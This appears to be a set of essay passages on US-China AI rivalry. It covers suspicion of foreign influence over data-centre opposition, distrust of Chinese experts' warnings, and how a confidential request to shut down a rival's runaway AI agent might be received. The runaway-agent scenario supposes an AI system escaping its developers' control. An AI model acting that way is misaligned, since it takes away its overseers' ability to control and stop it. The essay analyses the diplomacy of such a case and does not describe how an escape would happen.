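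Those who blame China for local opposition to data centres have to show that the accounts caused it, not only that they exist, because foreign propagandists often find it easier to join a quarrel than to start one. An investigator would look for towns where the foreign posts came before the first petitions, and for residents who changed their minds after seeing the posts. People who live near a proposed data centre may have their own worries about electricity bills, water or noise, and whether those worries are justified doesn't depend on who repeats them online.

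Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have recognised that communities near data centres had real concerns. People's Daily Online reports that he called it critical to stay ahead of China in AI and said technology companies had to do more to address those concerns.

But he publicly attacked an event at which Senator Bernie Sanders hosted Chinese AI experts. Some caution about such experts is fair. China's government can pressure people who work in the country, so they may not be free to contradict it, and China would gain if only the United States slowed down. But these experts took part openly, unlike someone behind a fake account, and Americans could judge their arguments for themselves.

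Americans with no obvious reason to help China were giving many of the same warnings about losing control of AI that a Chinese expert might give. Amodei, for example, was arguing for chip controls at the time. An American who took the danger seriously when Amodei described it but dismissed it when a Chinese scientist did would be showing reactive devaluation. It could still be reasonable to reject the scientist's proposed remedy if it would slow down American companies but not Chinese ones.

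American officials are right to investigate foreign accounts, especially after Volt Typhoon. Their suspicion becomes paranoid when they treat any objection to a data centre as evidence of Chinese influence, because then nothing residents say could prove that the objection is their own.

Some people in both Beijing and Washington think calls for caution serve the other side, partly because of the terms proposed. A slowdown in America alone would help China catch up, while a slower global pace combined with chip controls would help America stay ahead. A proposal that set both sides back about equally would be harder to dismiss, but also harder to check.

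### From a public argument to a secret request

All of these sources were addressing an audience. The Global Times writes for readers at home and abroad, American companies need investors and friendly regulators, and American politicians were approaching the midterm elections in November. Their statements are good evidence of which accusations are popular but only fair evidence of what governments believe.

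Suppose Chinese state media would denounce an American warning 90 per cent of the time when China's leaders disbelieved it, and 80 per cent of the time when the leaders took it seriously but disliked the terms. An American analyst who thought the two cases equally likely before reading an angry editorial should afterwards put the chance that Beijing disbelieved the warning at only 53 per cent. Putin's "blackmail" speech before the Crocus City Hall attack was similarly misleading.

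Bessent's record also shows that public statements can differ from policy. He attacked a meeting with Chinese AI experts but worked on the incident channel.

Amodei forecast what would happen over the next year and proposed limits that might last for several years. Nobody can check such a forecast in an evening, so people naturally ask who benefits. A confidential shutdown request, by contrast, would name particular buildings and a particular agent, and B's engineers could start looking at once. Secrecy might also let B's leaders agree without appearing to give in to a rival. But they would have less time, and no outside experts to tell them that they were being unreasonable.

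If the request came from Washington, Chinese officials would probably remember what Trump said the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns and said that "whoever wins AI wins". One official could argue that a president who didn't believe in runaway AI and wanted to win must be using the emergency as a pretext. Another could answer that only strong evidence would make such a president admit he had been wrong. Both arguments are reasonable, and Washington could strengthen the second by explaining what had changed Trump's mind.
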